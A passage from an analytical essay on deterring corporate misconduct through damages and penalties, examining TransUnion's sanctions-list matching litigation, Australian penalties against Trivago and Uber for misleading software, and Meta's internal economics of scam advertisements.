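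Ramirez sued in February 2012 on behalf of all 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a letter between January and July 2011 that described them as potential matches for the sanctions list but did not explain how to dispute this. They had asked for their own credit reports, which TransUnion sent first, without the alert. The trial evidence showed that none of them was on the list.

In June 2017 the jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the accuracy duty and two duties about what it must tell consumers. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. The jury did not divide the money among the three violations, so the amount awarded for inaccurate matching is unknown.

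By then TransUnion had already changed the matching. It had told the Treasury in February 2011 that new software, due in the third quarter of that year, would allow it to compare birth dates. Yet the ten-year rule was still a draft in an internal analysis that used the sanctions list of September 2012, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found that the company relied on names alone until 2013. The change came after Ramirez sued and four years before the verdict. The lawsuit may have sped it up, but TransUnion had begun planning it earlier, probably because of Cortez and the Treasury's complaints. In the meantime, as Corley noted, the company never considered changing its vendor or suspending sales of the alert.

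The Ninth Circuit upheld the statutory damages in 2020 but reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 per person, four times the statutory sum, which it held was the highest ratio the Constitution allowed on the facts of the case. That limit depends on the victims' award, not on the firm's gain or its chance of being caught. A jury also may not punish a firm directly for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. These two limits make it hard to increase punitive damages to account for violations that never reach a court.

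### TransUnion's defence

TransUnion argued that it sold a screening tool and did not determine whether a customer was on the list. Under government guidance, lenders were supposed to look for possible matches and then compare the full list entry with everything they knew about the customer. TransUnion supplied the entry, and its contracts prohibited lenders from rejecting anyone because of the alert alone. Federal examiners also expected screening software to catch variations in spelling.

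Some of this is persuasive, because a search that accepts only perfect matches would miss a listed person if one letter of the name were changed. But TransUnion could have compared birth dates while still tolerating differences in spelling. Lenders also did not behave as expected under the contracts. The manager who handled Cortez's purchase had never seen such an alert, and Ramirez's salesman refused to investigate further, although the dealership's own screening that day had found no match.

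TransUnion also told the Treasury that fewer than 0.5% of its searches produced a possible match. That rate doesn't measure how many of the alerts were correct. A million searches could produce up to 5,000 alerts, and the company could not identify one correct alert from all the years it had sold them.

TransUnion's best legal argument was that no appeals court had ruled on these alerts before 2010, so it could reasonably have believed that the Act did not cover them. The Ninth Circuit accepted that wilfulness might have been a difficult question if Ramirez had sued before the Cortez decision, but the argument had little force afterwards.

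### Who can sue, and what a firm expects to pay

The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) in June 2021, by five votes to four. It held that people have standing to claim damages in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm, even when Congress has given them a right to sue. The Court found that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to lenders during the class period had standing, because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not recover, because a false alert that stays in a company's files has not yet harmed anyone's reputation. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters.

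Judge McKeown had taken a similar view in a partial dissent at the Ninth Circuit. She wrote that the trial had been about Ramirez's experience and that there was no evidence any other class member had even opened the letters. This is a reasonable objection to compensating the whole class, but the distinction between class members is much less useful for deterrence. TransUnion used the same matching for all 8,185 people, and whether a lender saw a person's alert depended on whether that person happened to apply for credit in those seven months.

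The parties settled in 2022 for about $9 million, close to what the reduced award would have totaled if only the 1,853 had received it.

| Stage | Award per person | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, 2017 | $7,337.30 | 8,185 | $60.1 million |
| Ninth Circuit, 2020 | $4,921.10 | 8,185 | $40.3 million |
| Same award, only people with standing | $4,921.10 | 1,853 | $9.1 million |

A firm that estimates its liability in advance can now leave out everyone whose false record it has not yet sent to anybody, which in this case is 77% of the class. To restore the $40.3 million total, each remaining person would have to receive nearly $22,000, or 4.4 times as much. But each could receive at most $5,000, because statutory damages are limited to $1,000 and punitive damages to four times that.

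The class included only a small share of the people affected. It covered seven months of a product that TransUnion had sold since 2002, and only people who had asked for their own reports. TransUnion's head of consumer communications knew of no notice to any consumer about the alerts before January 2011, so earlier victims could learn of them only by chance. Few people complained even when they knew. In answers to Ramirez's lawyers, also in the record printed for the U.S. Supreme Court, TransUnion counted about 1,701 letters to Californians and about 84 disputes from them, roughly one dispute for every twenty letters.

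The courts never established how much TransUnion gained from the alert, so it is uncertain whether the $9 million exceeded that gain. After the verdict, the company offered evidence of its 2011 revenue from the alert and asked the judge to reduce the statutory damages to no more than that amount. Corley refused to admit the evidence because TransUnion had chosen not to present it at trial. The request only makes sense if the revenue was below the jury's $8 million in statutory damages, so the settlement probably exceeded a full year's revenue from the alert. It may well have exceeded the cost of adding a birth-date check. But a firm deciding in 2005 or 2010 would not have expected to pay $9 million. It had seen one customer win $150,000, and it could reasonably have expected few others to find out and sue.

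### Civil penalties for tenant screening

Regulators can seek civil penalties without finding victims who have standing. In October 2023 the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) settled with TransUnion over the reports it sold to landlords. They alleged that the company had again failed to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and that its reports included sealed eviction cases, omitted or misstated how cases had ended, and listed a single case several times. TransUnion agreed to pay $11 million in redress to consumers and a $4 million civil penalty.

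The CFPB was still active in January 2025, when it ordered Equifax, another of the three large agencies, to pay a $15 million civil penalty for poor investigations of consumers' disputes and faulty software that had produced wrong credit scores. That month it also sued Experian over its handling of disputes. The bureau retreated after the change of administration. In February it dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion that concerned marketing, not accuracy. In May it withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including a 2021 opinion that matching people by name alone is not a reasonable procedure under the Act. The withdrawal did not change the Act or overturn Cortez, so someone whose report reaches a lender with a false match can still sue.

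## Uber's fare estimates and Trivago's rankings in the Australian courts

In 2022 the Federal Court of Australia penalised two companies for misleading customers through their software. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, promised the best price but often gave first place to more expensive offers from booking sites that paid it higher fees. Uber's app overestimated taxi fares in Sydney and warned riders about cancellation fees they did not owe. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, brought both cases and asked for civil penalties, so the judges had to decide how large a penalty would deter. Trivago's judge had detailed figures for the company's gain, but Uber's had almost none. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

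### What a civil penalty is for

Nine days before the Trivago judgment, Australia's highest court ruled on the purpose of civil penalties in a case about a building union. The union had a long-standing, unlawful policy that only union members could work on its sites. In 2018 its delegate on a site in Victoria, Mr Pattinson, told two solar panel installers that they had to join. A trial judge ordered Pattinson to pay $6,000 and the union $63,000, the maximum for a single violation. According to AGS's *Express law No. 307* (2022), a note by the Australian government's lawyers, courts had already found more than 150 violations by the union, and the trial judge thought the union regarded the penalties as an acceptable cost. An appeals court reduced both penalties because it considered them out of proportion to the seriousness of the conduct.

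In *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Pattinson & Anor* (2022), the High Court of Australia held that the purpose of a civil penalty is primarily, if not solely, to deter further violations. Retribution, the idea that a punishment should fit the crime, belongs to criminal sentencing, in the court's view. A court may therefore impose the maximum penalty for a fairly minor violation if nothing less would deter further ones. *Desert and deterrence* (Bar News, 2022) explains that, on the High Court's theory, a penalty should make breaking the law an economically irrational choice.

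The same reasoning limits penalties to what is reasonably necessary to deter. A court must balance deterrence against "oppressive severity" and cannot add a sum to express disapproval. Justice Edelman agreed about the union but dissented on Pattinson's own penalty. Pattinson was by then 70 and retired, this was his first violation, and two people had lost one day's work because of it.

The High Court's ruling concerned employment law, but the Federal Court has since applied it to consumer law. In principle, the ruling allows a multiplier. Its limit on penalties does not depend on what the victims receive, unlike the limit on punitive damages in the TransUnion case. But the High Court gave no formula, and neither the Trivago judge nor the Uber judge estimated the chance of detection.

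### How fees decided which hotel offer came first

Trivago collected hotel prices from booking sites and earned a fee each time a user clicked on one of their offers. For each hotel, an algorithm chose one offer to display in large green type, and the rest appeared in smaller type or behind a button. Moshinsky (2022) explained in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* that the fee the booking site would pay was a very significant factor in that choice. Trivago did not display offers with fees below a minimum.

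The algorithm worked as Trivago had designed it, but it was an inaccurate guide to the cheapest price, which Trivago's television advertisements promised to show until April 2018. Experts for both sides agreed that in 66.8% of listings the algorithm had selected an offer when a cheaper one was available. About 93% of the 111 million clicks between December 2016 and September 2019 were on the green offer. About 57 million of those green-offer clicks were on an offer that was not the cheapest for that hotel.

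Trivago pointed out that some of its prices were wrong because it stored them for up to four hours. Smaller booking sites could not have handled constant requests for live prices. Fixing this kind of error may cost more than it is worth. But the stored prices had nothing to do with the ranking, which Trivago could have changed by giving less weight to its own fees.

Trivago's records show that it earned about $92 million, or about $1.71 a click, from clicks on green offers that were not the cheapest (leaving out a map version of the site). It would have earned $53 million to $58 million less if the same users had clicked on the cheapest offers, so the ranking was worth about a dollar a click.

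Travellers also paid more for their rooms. The two sides estimated the difference at $37 million, or about $30 million after allowing for cancelled bookings. Trivago had repaid none of it.

The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least $90 million, and Trivago proposed no more than $15 million. Moshinsky ordered Trivago to pay $44.7 million, having reduced the penalty by 10% because Trivago had helped to prepare the agreed figures.

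| Measure | Amount | Penalty as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| All click fees from the Australian site | $178 million | 0.25 |
| Fees from green offers that were not the cheapest | $92 million | 0.49 |
| Extra fees from those offers | $53–58 million | 0.77–0.84 |
| Travellers' loss | $30 million | 1.5 |
| Profit on the extra fees, by Trivago's method | $1.7 million | 26 |

### Was the gain $53 million or $1.7 million?

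The penalty was smaller than the extra fees but 26 times the profit Trivago said it had made from them. Whether it outweighed Trivago's gain depends on which figure correctly measures that gain.

Trivago argued that it spent about three-quarters of its Australian revenue on advertising and kept only 3.25% as profit. At that margin, the profit on $53 million is $1.7 million. According to Corrs' *Civil penalties can come at a premium*, an account by the ACCC's lawyers, the regulator replied that the main expense reducing Trivago's profit was the same advertising that the court had found seriously misleading, so it would be wrong to let Trivago deduct it. Moshinsky thought both revenue and profit were relevant, but treated the extra fees, "or at least a large part" of them, as a benefit to Trivago.

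Trivago's gain is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned with an honest ranking, so an average profit margin is the wrong way to calculate it. Putting the cheapest offer first would not have reduced Trivago's advertising or staff costs. If it had spent the same amounts, it would have lost nearly all of the $53 million, and its Australian business would have made a large loss over three years instead of a $6.7 million profit. However, Trivago would probably have bought less advertising if it had earned less from each click. The gain was therefore somewhat less than $53 million, though probably much closer to that than to $1.7 million.

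The table below gives the chance of having to pay above which each penalty would have made the ranking unprofitable.

| Penalty | If the gain was $1.7 million | If the gain was $53 million |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million, Trivago's proposal | 11% | Profitable even if certain to pay |
| $44.7 million, the court's order | 4% | Profitable even if certain to pay |
| $90 million, the ACCC's proposal | 2% | 59% |

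Moshinsky rejected a $15 million penalty because companies would see it as an acceptable cost of doing business, but on the higher estimate of the gain, they would see $44.7 million the same way.

### Uber's overestimated taxi fares

Until August 2020, people in Sydney could book an ordinary taxi through Uber's app, a service called UberTaxi. The app showed an estimated fare range before they confirmed. In June 2018 Uber changed the algorithm that produced these ranges. Over the next two years, riders took about 129,000 UberTaxi trips, and the estimate was too high on about 89% of them. The new algorithm applied multipliers for both time and distance, whereas taxis charged for either time or distance, depending on their speed. That difference may explain the overestimates, though the court made no finding on it.

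Riders paid the correct, lower fare. But an inflated taxi estimate would make UberX and Uber's other ride services look cheaper, and Uber earned a fee on those rides too, so it may have had a motive to leave the estimates wrong. The ACCC argued that people could not make an informed choice about transport without knowing what a taxi would cost.

Uber and the ACCC agreed on a penalty of $26 million before the regulator filed the case, with $8 million for the taxi estimates and $18 million for the cancellation warnings. Australian courts usually accept agreed penalties because settlements save time and make outcomes predictable. But at a hearing in July, Justice O'Bryan called the sum "excessive" and asked for more evidence, as Mallesons reported in *Judge Casts Doubt on "Uber" Penalty* (2022). O'Bryan reduced the penalty for the taxi estimates to $3 million and left the other $18 million unchanged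 in the Federal Court of Australia's December decision, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Uber B.V.* (2022).

The ACCC had given three main reasons for the $26 million: the legal maximum was trillions of dollars, Uber was very large, and Uber had agreed to pay. O'Bryan accepted that each was relevant but held that together they were a "wholly inadequate foundation" for a penalty. The court also needed to know what harm the conduct could have done, why it happened and what Uber stood to gain. The ACCC replied that if O'Bryan was unhappy with how the penalty was split between the two violations, he could raise the amount for the warnings and still reach $26 million. O'Bryan found no principle to support this because the violations were unrelated.

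No one had shown that the taxi estimates caused a significant loss. Anyone put off by an estimate could have hailed a taxi or taken another Uber ride, which cost less on average. Taxi drivers may have lost bookings, but neither side had measured how far the estimates exceeded the fares. Neither side explained why Uber would benefit from reducing demand for one of its own services, so the theory that the estimates steered riders to UberX was never tested.

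UberTaxi's figures give a rough upper limit on Uber's gain from the faulty estimates. Riders took about 28,000 UberTaxi trips a month in 2017, compared with an average of about 4,900 while Uber displayed the estimates. If the estimates caused the whole decline and every lost trip moved to another Uber service, Uber's other services gained about 610,000 trips. At the judge's assumed fare of $25, and if Uber kept 20% to 25% of each fare, as it did with cancellation fees, it would have earned $3 million to $4 million from those trips, minus what it would have earned on the taxi trips. The real figure is probably far smaller, because taxis were already more expensive. Still, the $3 million penalty would barely have matched the gain in this extreme case.

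Uber also saved the cost of checking its taxi fare estimates, though this would have been very small. It had both the estimates and the actual fares but did not compare them until the ACCC sent it a formal notice in July 2020. In some other countries, Uber avoided the problem by not displaying taxi estimates at all. The penalty was large enough to make a routine check worthwhile.

### How far a company's size should count

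The High Court had said in the union case that a rich violator needs a larger financial incentive to obey the law than a poor one. O'Bryan did not dispute this, but held that a court cannot set a penalty by the violator's size without also considering the conduct and its possible harm. Uber's Australian business had revenue of about $1 billion in 2020, but UberTaxi accounted for less than 1% of its rides in Sydney.

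This is close to Becker's view that penalties should not depend on the offender's income. A firm's size is useful mainly as a clue to how much it could have gained. Size may also matter if a large company's managers do not notice small penalties.

O'Bryan's emphasis on harm is harder to reconcile with the High Court's reasoning. The judge called harm the starting point and said that severe penalties are inappropriate for conduct that could not hurt anyone. But a penalty based on harm may not deter a violation when the firm's gain exceeds that harm. O'Bryan did treat Uber's potential gain as highly relevant, so the judgment does not rule out a larger penalty in such a case, but it requires the regulator to prove the gain.

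### The cancellation warning

The evidence on the cancellation warnings was better. Riders who tried to cancel most kinds of Uber trip saw a message that they might have to pay a small fee, even during the first five minutes, when cancelling was free. In March 2018 Uber tested a message stating that there would be no fee, and cancellations in the United States rose by 1.6%. Uber could have displayed accurate messages in Australia from that month but did not until September 2021. By 2019 two senior managers in Australia had received information about the tests.

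Uber nevertheless gained little from the warning. In 7.39 million bookings for Uber's main services, riders asked to cancel during the free period and saw the warning, but they kept only 27,313 of those trips, about 0.4%. O'Bryan multiplied the kept trips by $25 to estimate the riders' loss at about $700,000, only part of which went to Uber.

Uber's test suggests a larger effect. If accurate messages had increased these cancellations in Australia by 1.6%, riders would have cancelled about 120,000 more trips, worth roughly $3 million in fares. The difference may be because people who saw the warning once stopped trying to cancel later trips, but O'Bryan considered this too speculative to count. Even then, the $18 million penalty was six times the fares, so the warning would have been unprofitable if Uber had at least a one-in-six chance of having to pay.

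### The maximum penalty, then and now

Under Australian consumer law, the maximum penalty for each violation is the larger of a fixed sum and a multiple of the benefit the firm gained. If the court cannot determine the benefit, a share of the firm's turnover replaces the multiple.

| Date of conduct | Fixed sum | Multiple of the benefit | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2018 | $1.1 million | None | None |
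| From September 2018 | $10 million | Three times | 10% |
| After the 2022 reform | $50 million | Three times | 30% |
| From 28 March 2026 | $100 million | Three times | 30% |

The Australian Treasury's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Competition and Consumer Reforms No. 1)* (2022), a draft explanation of the 2022 reform, explains that the 30% is calculated on adjusted turnover during the period of the breach instead of one year's turnover, so a firm that breaks the law for longer can face a higher maximum penalty.

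The government introduced the latest change on 25 March 2026, and both houses had passed it by the next day (Parliament of Australia, *Treasury Laws Amendment (Doubling Penalties for ACCC Enforcement) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government was worried about petrol companies profiting from conflict in the Middle East, but the new maximum penalty applies across the economy (Australian Treasury, *New legislation passes parliament to double penalties for petrol price misconduct*, 2026). Katdare, Zotova and Wu calculate in *Double trouble* (2026) that the fixed sum for consumer violations has risen nearly a hundredfold in eight years.

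These increases may matter for a company that commits one large violation, such as a cartel agreement, but they change little when software repeats the same false statement, because each statement is a separate violation. For the taxi estimates, the maximum was 10% of turnover, or $76.5 million, for each of about 114,600 violations. O'Bryan put the total at several trillion dollars, and the total for the cancellation warnings at more than $100 trillion. These totals were too large to help the judge set a penalty, so he relied on other factors.

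Counting each statement separately also makes the limit of three times the benefit irrelevant. Each misdirected click earned Trivago about an extra dollar, so the fixed sum of $10 million applied instead of $3. The penalty was smaller relative to the gain after the maximum per statement rose from $1.1 million to $10 million. Trivago's penalty was $30.6 million for the 17 months to April 2018, before the rise, or 85% to 96% of its extra fees. For the last seven months of the conduct, it was $4.9 million, or 54% to 61%. Moshinsky considered the earlier conduct worse because of the television advertisements.

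### Proving the gain

A regulator that wants to know what an algorithm earned needs the company's own records, whereas the EPA can work from the price of equipment. Trivago's records were unusually helpful because they included the fee for every click and the fee it would have received for the cheapest offer. But Trivago did not know which clicks had led to bookings, so the parties had to estimate this from booking sites that shared their data, where about 3% of clicks led to a booking. An Expedia manager supplied the figure for cancellations.

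The ACCC obtained these figures after more than three years of litigation, including a full trial. Uber had settled before the case began, and nobody had yet collected the equivalent evidence. After the July hearing, the court sent both sides a list of questions about fares, fees and what Uber's staff had known, and the answers took about two months. O'Bryan inferred that the ACCC had never asked for this information and wondered how the regulator had arrived at the penalty. The detailed figures remain confidential, so outsiders cannot check the result. Mallesons' *Court Requires 'Uber' Evidence for 'Uber' Penalty* (2022) predicted that companies and regulators may hesitate to propose large penalties with little evidence.

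The ACCC's approach has some merit. Uber knew far more about its gain than the regulator did, and it had agreed to pay $8 million for the taxi estimates. A company would not usually accept a penalty much larger than it expected a court to impose. But it might do so to avoid a trial and bad publicity, and O'Bryan declined to guess at Uber's reasons.

Australian courts treat a lack of evidence of loss as a reason for a lower penalty, so a company may do better not to investigate its own errors. Uber's test of the cancellation message showed that it knew accurate messages would cost it money, and O'Bryan gave this as an important reason for the $18 million penalty. Nobody had tested the taxi estimates, so there was no comparable evidence against Uber.

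The turnover rule partly addresses this problem. If a court cannot determine the benefit, the maximum can rise to 30% of turnover, which gives a company with a small gain a reason to prove it. But the rule affects only the maximum, which has little influence when there are millions of violations. A stronger version would apply the same idea to the penalty itself. The court would start with all the revenue connected to the false statements and deduct only what the company could prove it would have earned anyway. For Trivago, the court would have started with $92 million, and deductions based on the company's own records would have reduced that to between $53 million and $58 million. For Uber's taxi estimates, a court would also have to include rides on Uber's other services, and only Uber could show how many of those riders had first looked at the price of a taxi.

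## Meta's filter for scam advertisements

The Australian regulator needed three years of litigation to find out what Trivago's ranking had earned, but staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had themselves estimated what scam advertisements earned the company and compared it with the fines they expected. The news agency Reuters made their figures public in November and December 2025, when it described internal documents from Meta's finance, legal, safety and other teams. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories. Meta says they give a selective view that distorts its approach, and outsiders have only the passages that Reuters quoted or summarised. Even so, few firms have probably written down this comparison so plainly. Sums below are in US dollars.

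### The fines Meta expected

Advertisers on Meta's platforms bid against each other for space. Before each auction, Meta's software estimates how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if this estimate was at least 95%. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an auction. Staff called this a "penalty bid".

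Meta earned a lot from the scammers its filter let through. In late 2024 its staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. They estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

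In one document, staff also called fines for scam ads certain and anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, they calculated that scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months. They concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. They recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, instead of agreeing to vet advertisers more strictly.

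At that rate, Meta would earn $1 billion from its riskiest scam ads in about seven weeks. Undetected violations, which a penalty multiplier is meant to offset, would not explain the shortfall, because staff already assumed that Meta would have to pay. They expected a small penalty, even though the FTC had fined the company $5 billion over privacy in 2019.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking measures that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Honest ads that the team blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. Even if the team made no mistakes, the limit was less than 4% of what the ads with higher legal risk earned in six months. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, noted that giving up only $135 million would not solve a $16 billion problem.

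### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. The company later found that the true figure was lower, but Stone declined to give it. He said that Meta made the estimate to check its plans for spending on fraud prevention, and that it went ahead with that spending. He also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that Meta has no policy of acting only when forced.

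Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. He said that users and legitimate advertisers do not want scams, "and we don't want it either". In December he said that Meta's teams had doubled their target for reducing fraud (Fortune, 2025).

Some of this is plausible. In late 2024 Meta's executives set targets to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Meta would have struggled to reach the first target under a strict limit of 0.15% unless honest advertisers replaced almost all the lost revenue. But even the 2027 target would leave the share at more than half its original level.

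The fall in user reports is weaker evidence, because people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these.

### How much of the revenue was gain?

Comparing $7 billion a year with a $1 billion fine overstates what Meta gained. If Meta bans a scammer, another advertiser gets the space, usually for a little less, so Meta loses only the difference. If other advertisers would have replaced more than 86% of the $7 billion, a $1 billion fine would exceed a year's gain.

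The scammers' bids may also raise Meta's income from other advertisers. County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which began a Californian lawsuit over the ads, alleges that scammers drive up auction prices for legitimate advertisers. If so, counting only the scammers' payments would understate Meta's gain from the scam ads.

The closest thing to an estimate of the gain in the documents is staff's estimate of what Meta would lose by verifying the identity of every advertiser. Staff thought verification would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking advertisers who remained unverified could lose Meta up to 4.8% of its revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is about $7.9 billion, though some of it would have come from honest businesses. Staff accepted that verification would reduce scams, and Meta could have introduced it in any country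 in less than six weeks, but the company decided not to unless lawmakers insisted.

A fine of up to $1 billion could not justify verifying advertisers worldwide, which would make Meta spend and lose nearly $10 billion. Rules making Meta liable for its users' scam losses might justify it, because staff calculated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost the company as much as $9.3 billion. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures, and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

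### What a 95% threshold implies

Reuters did not report why Meta chose 95%. One interpretation, which is not Meta's stated method, is that the company was weighing the costs of two kinds of mistake. Let W be the cost to the firm of banning an honest advertiser, and M the cost to the firm of keeping a scammer. If the software is right that an advertiser has a probability p of being a scammer, a ban costs the firm (1 − p)W on average and keeping the advertiser costs pM. The firm should therefore ban the advertiser when:

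p > W/(W + M)

The right-hand side equals 95% only when W is 19 times M, so a firm that uses this threshold acts as if losing one honest customer were as bad as keeping 19 scammers.

M is low because it includes only a scammer's net cost to the firm. Complaints, users who leave and the expected penalty raise it, while the scammer's payments for ads reduce it. Victims' losses count only if they end up costing the firm money. If scammers paid the firm more than they cost it, M would be negative and the firm would have no financial reason to ban them.

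Suppose that wrongly banning an advertiser costs the firm $950. A scammer pays $200 more than the advertiser that would replace it, but causes the firm $250 of trouble, so M is $50 and the threshold is 95%. The table shows what happens when the law raises the expected penalty for each scammer the firm misses.

| Increase in expected penalty | M | Ban if certainty exceeds | Honest advertisers among the least certain bans |
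|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 95% | 5% |
| $100 | $150 | 86% | 14% |
| $450 | $500 | 66% | 34% |
| $900 | $950 | 50% | 50% |

With a one-in-four chance of paying, the $450 increase requires an actual penalty of $1,800 per missed scammer.

A lower threshold catches more scammers but also harms more honest businesses. If the software rates 1,000 advertisers as 80% likely to be fraudulent, and the ratings are accurate, 800 are scammers and 200 are honest. With M at $50, keeping them all costs the firm $40,000 and banning them all costs $190,000, so the firm keeps them. With M at $500, keeping them costs $400,000, so the firm bans them all, including the 200 honest businesses.

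Whether that is a good trade depends on losses that the firm leaves out of both M and W. A scammer will keep buying ads only if it expects to take more from victims than the ads cost, so the harm from a successful scam ad is generally larger than Meta's revenue from it, which is a reason to raise M. But a small shop that depends on Facebook for its customers may also lose much more from a wrongful ban than Meta does, so W is too low as well. A penalty for missed scams raises only M. Because of this problem, Obidzinski and Verdier conclude that a regulator needs at least two instruments. Here the second could be a right to a quick appeal or to compensation for wrongful bans.

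A firm can avoid some of this trade-off by getting better information. In Taiwan, Meta's analysts found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Checking identities therefore helps separate the 800 from the 200, whereas moving the threshold treats them all alike. A higher penalty makes investment in better information more worthwhile, provided the firm also loses something when it bans the wrong people.

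This interpretation fits another detail in the documents. Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes without losing access. A mistaken ban costs Meta more when the advertiser spends more, so W rises with the size of the account. A large scammer also reaches more victims, but M rises with the number of victims only if the expected penalty does.

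### Charging suspected scammers more

Penalty bids gave Meta an alternative to banning suspected scammers or ignoring them. Charging suspects more makes fraud more expensive, so fewer scam ads win auctions. An honest advertiser whom the software suspects is also better off paying more than being unable to advertise.

Meta keeps the money, so Uren argues that charging scammers more is as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to keep scammers away. In the formula, each extra dollar that a scammer pays reduces M by a dollar and makes a ban less attractive. The documents partly support this, since staff expected higher prices to offset some of the revenue Meta lost by selling fewer scam ads.

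However, Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue. If so, the programme cost Meta a little money, which counts against the idea that its purpose was profit. The tests do not show whether Meta would have banned more of these advertisers if it could not charge them extra. Paying the surcharge to the state or to victims would still deter scammers but remove Meta's financial interest in it. Rob Leathern, a former Facebook executive, has suggested going further and making platforms give up any revenue from scam ads.

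### What Meta did when governments threatened more

If Meta's enforcement depends on the expected penalty, it should be stricter where governments threaten larger penalties. The documents contain good evidence that it is. In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulatory action soon.

Taiwan is the clearest example. In 2023 it passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta got the extension it asked for but still did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would owe $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then hurried to verify its advertisers before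 the deadline.

A fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad presented Meta with a very different calculation from a $1 billion fine. Staff estimated that ads worth $342 million a year, about 18% of Meta's Taiwanese business, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. Fines for only 1,900 unverified scam ads would equal that amount.

Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96% and scam ads impersonating people by 94%. It also credits its own scanning software, a portal for public complaints and partnerships with companies, so the declines can't all be attributed to verification. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it.

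Taiwan's actual fines were modest, at about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. Most of that was one fine of NT$15 million, or about $500,000, for failing to disclose who was behind ads on Facebook. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the interior ministry had flagged 23 cases, so that fine works out to about $22,000 per case. So far the threat has had more effect than the fines, but it can become less effective if a company learns that the usual penalty is much smaller than the one threatened.

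Some of the harm also moved abroad. When Taiwan's rules blocked ads there, Meta's system showed them more often to people in other countries, and Meta recovered much of the revenue that way. Its staff wrote that verification would only shift the harm unless every country enforced it. A penalty in one country can therefore change a firm's conduct there without costing the firm much or protecting people elsewhere.

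Meta feared that Japan would require verification, and responded partly by making the government less likely to notice scam ads. It removed scam ads in large numbers, but it also worked out which words and celebrity names people used to look for scams in its public Ad Library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. Within a few months staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days. Japan did not introduce the requirement. Stone said this is not misleading, because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms. That is true of each deleted ad, but cleaning up the ads that regulators are likely to search for makes the remaining problem look smaller than it is. Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

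Meta faced no comparable threat over advertising from China. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. According to Stone, the team was always temporary and Zuckerberg had asked for greater efforts worldwide. Still, the earlier drop shows that Meta was technically able to reduce the share. When an employee asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind many of the violations, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high".

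A Reuters reporter found the same difference between countries in November 2025, when he placed ads promising a return of 10% a week. According to the account reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's system blocked him from advertising in Taiwan and Singapore, which require verification. The ads ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, where more than 20,000 people saw them.

### The lawsuits, and what they could cost

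The Reuters stories led to several lawsuits against Meta in the United States. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025 and repeatedly cited the first Reuters article, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. It is seeking civil penalties and disgorgement of profits, according to St. John Tradewinds' *VIDOJ Sues Meta Over Child Safety and Online Fraud*. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a non-profit group, sued in Washington, DC, in April. Three users who had lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued in September, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

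Santa Clara County's May 2026 suit seeks a civil penalty for each unlawful act, further penalties for acts against elderly or disabled people, and restitution. It also asks the court to triple the total. Tripling would be the right multiplier if Meta expected to pay for one violation in three.

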